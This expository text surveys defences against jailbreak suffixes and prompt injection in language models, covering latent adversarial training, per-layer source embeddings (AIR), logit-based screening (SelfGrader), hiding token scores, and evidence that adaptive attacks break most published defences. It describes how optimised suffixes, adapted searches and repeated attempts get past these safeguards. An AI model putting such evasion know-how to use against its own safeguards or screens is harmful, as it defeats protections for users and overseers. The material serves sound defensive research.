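Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and trains it to respond correctly anyway. The most direct version uses optimised strings, but finding them is slow. Latent adversarial training saves time by changing the model's hidden vectors instead, because ordinary gradient descent can find these changes in a few steps.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, made this cheaper still. They freeze the model and train only a small correction to its hidden vectors:

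h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R picks out a few directions in the hidden vector h. The correction replaces the components of h along those directions with learned values, Wh + b, and leaves the rest unchanged. The method creates the training attacks using a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B classifying film reviews. An attack succeeds if a GCG suffix makes the model output the wrong label.

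| Training | GCG success | Accuracy without attack | Operations per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 98% | – |
| Pool of optimised strings (R2D2) | 58% | 100% | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Changes to input embeddings | 8% | 98% | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Changes to hidden vectors, full training | 2% | 95% | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Changes to hidden vectors, small correction | 15% | 98% | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

The small correction has only 0.0066% as many parameters as the full model, and training it saves far more memory than computation. It protects less well than full latent training, sometimes much less well. On Qwen-2.5-3B, random suffixes still succeeded 38% of the time with the correction, compared with 6% after full latent training.

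The defence's effect depends heavily on which tokens are corrected. On Pythia-1.4B, correcting only the last token left GCG's success rate at 61%, while correcting the last 20 tokens lowered it to 26%. When only the last token is corrected, the uncorrected tokens can still influence it through attention in later layers. He and colleagues report that correcting the end of the text also helps against optimised tokens at the front or in the middle.

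These tests used classifiers with a handful of possible labels, and a chat model can go wrong in far more ways. R2D2 also exists as a chat model, and a handwritten prompt with random search jailbroke it every time. In a simpler repair, Li and Liu trained two chat models to refuse requests that carried four of their suffixes. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, four other suffixes still succeeded on 63.8% of requests, and a fresh search found new ones that succeeded on 56.2%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.5% and 0%, and refusals of harmless requests rose only to 1.7%. The larger model seems to have learned to resist more than the four suffixes used in training, but this result comes from a single training configuration.

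### Ranking instructions by source

Prompt injection is possible partly because a language model receives the user's instructions and the data as one sequence of tokens. Kariyappa and Suh compared three ways of marking where each token comes from:

- special delimiter tokens at the start of each part of the input
- a learned vector, added to the embedding of every token, that depends on the token's source
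- separate learned vectors of this kind in every layer, a method they call Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR)

In AIR, a token with source k enters layer j as x + sⱼ(k), where x is its usual vector and sⱼ(k) is the learned vector for that layer and source. Kariyappa and Suh argue that a source signal added only at the input weakens as it passes through the layers. The training data for all the models also included examples in which the data contained an instruction that the model should ignore.

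The attack used GCG with momentum to optimise a 100-token prefix for the "hacked!" instruction. The table shows its success rates against models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Vectors at the input | Vectors in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5% | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

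AIR adds about 0.005% to the parameter count of Llama-3.1-8B and hardly any computation when the model runs. The quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same in most cases. The main exception was a 4.2% drop for Llama-3.1-8B after training on correct answers alone, without rejected ones.

The search ran for only 200 steps, and the attack's loss generally fell with more steps, so a longer search might succeed more often. Kariyappa and Suh offer no formal guarantee and tested only single-turn conversations.

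A stronger optimiser can defeat a defence more reliably. *Claudini* tested this on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist instructions in a separate role for untrusted input. The attack placed a 20-token suffix in that role and tried to make the model answer "Hacked" to 50 ordinary instructions. The best older method, after tuning, succeeded in 82% of cases. The best methods written by AI agents succeeded in every case, although the agents had developed them on other models with random targets.

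On the 8B version, the best agent-written method succeeded in 92% of cases. The budget was 10¹⁷ operations for the small model and 10¹⁸ for the large one. These budgets allow a roughly similar number of steps, so the larger model was no harder to attack in this test. An A100 graphics processor could perform 10¹⁸ operations in just under an hour at peak speed. *Claudini* did not test AIR, and these optimisers may succeed against it more often than GCG, which had low success rates.

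### Screening messages and answers

A screening model can judge what a message asks for instead of how unusual its wording is. SelfGrader, the method of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, asks a model to rate the harmfulness of a message from 0 to 100 and includes rated examples in the prompt. It then reads the logits of the 101 number tokens, turns them into probabilities, and calculates the average rating:

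s = Σₙ n · p(n)

This uses more information than the single number the model would have written. In a second prompt, the model rates how harmless the message is, and the final score is the average of the harm rating and 100 minus the harmlessness rating. If the harm rating is 80 and the harmlessness rating is 30, the score is (80 + 70)/2, or 75. SelfGrader blocks any message that scores above 50.

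When Llama-3-8B screened its own input, GCG's success rate fell from 13% to zero. Across six kinds of attack, 2.5% of the attack prompts got past SelfGrader, compared with 70% for Llama Guard. These pass rates are more informative than the success rates, because the attacks worked only 10% of the time without a defence. SelfGrader blocked 1.9% of harmless prompts, but would have blocked 29% without its second prompt. It added 0.77 seconds of delay and 640 megabytes of memory use.

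The rating is itself a next-token prediction, so an attacker could try to force a low rating. Zhang and colleagues tested a random search that targeted the screening decision, and it never succeeded. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one type of adapted attack.

A filter on the model's answers does not depend on what the optimised string looks like. When Li and Liu filtered answers with Llama Guard 3, the eight-try success rates fell to 6.1% for random strings, 8.5% for GCG and 17.5% for the logit-gap suffixes. Adding the perplexity filter lowered GCG's success rate to 1% or less but left the logit-gap suffixes at about 17%. Zhang and colleagues measured a much smaller effect from filtering answers with Llama Guard, which lowered GCG's success rate from 13% to 9%.

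Screening for harmful content does little to stop attacks whose target output is harmless text. If a prefix makes a model answer "Maple", or report that there are no unread emails, the answer contains nothing harmful to detect.

### Withholding scores

A provider can also hide the log-probabilities that a logit-based search relies on. Even limiting them to the top 20 scores makes the logit-gap search choose worse tokens. An attacker can still find strings on an open model and reuse them on the provider's model, but this may not work well. Li and Liu's suffixes succeeded on 5.4% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 4.0% for a stock opening alone. That difference could be due to chance.

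Hiding token scores also deprives ordinary developers of a way to estimate how confident a model is in its answer. SelfGrader needs the scores too, so a customer who cannot see them for a commercial model has to run the screening on a separate model.

### Why tests on fixed strings overrate a defence

Suppose S(x) is the success rate of string x against a defended model, and x₀ is a string that someone optimised without the defence. Then

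S(x₀) ≤ maxₓ S(x)

Testing a defence on fixed strings measures how often those strings still succeed, but a determined attacker looks for strings that come close to the highest success rate possible against the defended model. Optimised strings are brittle, so almost any change to the model or its input can make the fixed strings' success rate small.

Testing only handwritten attacks can make a weak defence look almost perfect. In Kariyappa and Suh's experiments on Qwen-2.5-7B, four types of handwritten injection succeeded at most 3.8% of the time even without a defence. With delimiters and training on correct answers alone, they succeeded at most 1% of the time, but the optimised prefix succeeded 88% of the time.

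Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero, and the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

- Two defences that use prompts to emphasise the user's task had success rates as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with adapted ones.
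- Meta-SecAlign went from 2% to 96% on tasks for AI agents.
- Against StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, adapted prefixes forced the target word in every case tested.
- Three of four screening models failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

Many of these attacks were readable text, so blocking gibberish isn't enough to stop them. For the same reason, the results don't show that a token search like GCG would break all 12 defences, and Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences, and collectively they succeeded in every scenario. An automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected subset, but the comparison is uneven because the human figure combines many people's attempts.

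Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence can overfit to a small collection of known attacks, while a real attacker will try something else. In their view, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the training loop itself optimises new attacks, and only against those kinds of attack. This fits the film-review results, where training with fresh changes to the hidden vectors at every step protected the model much better than training with a pool of stored strings.

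### Does it help to make attacks more expensive?

Defenders can reply that most attackers lack the access and resources that these tests assume. The attacks on Meta-SecAlign in *Claudini*, for instance, need white-box access. Detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks, so even Nasr and colleagues call them "useful—but limited".

Requiring more computation per attack may not be much of an obstacle, though. Boreiko and colleagues compared their token-pair filter with one that uses Llama-2-7B's own perplexity. Adapted random search succeeded on 62% of 50 requests against either filter, down from 90% without one. The perplexity filter raised the median number of operations per attack about sevenfold, to 2.3 × 10¹⁷, and the token-pair filter raised it by half. An A100 at peak speed could perform 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations in about 12 minutes. Boreiko and colleagues argue that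 the extra computation creates a false sense of security, and Nasr and colleagues likewise reject the idea that a defence is secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a partial defence. An injected instruction that works 2.8% of the time has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts. A partial defence therefore helps most when attackers get few attempts. Limits on repeated queries or alerts after a blocked message can help keep that number low.
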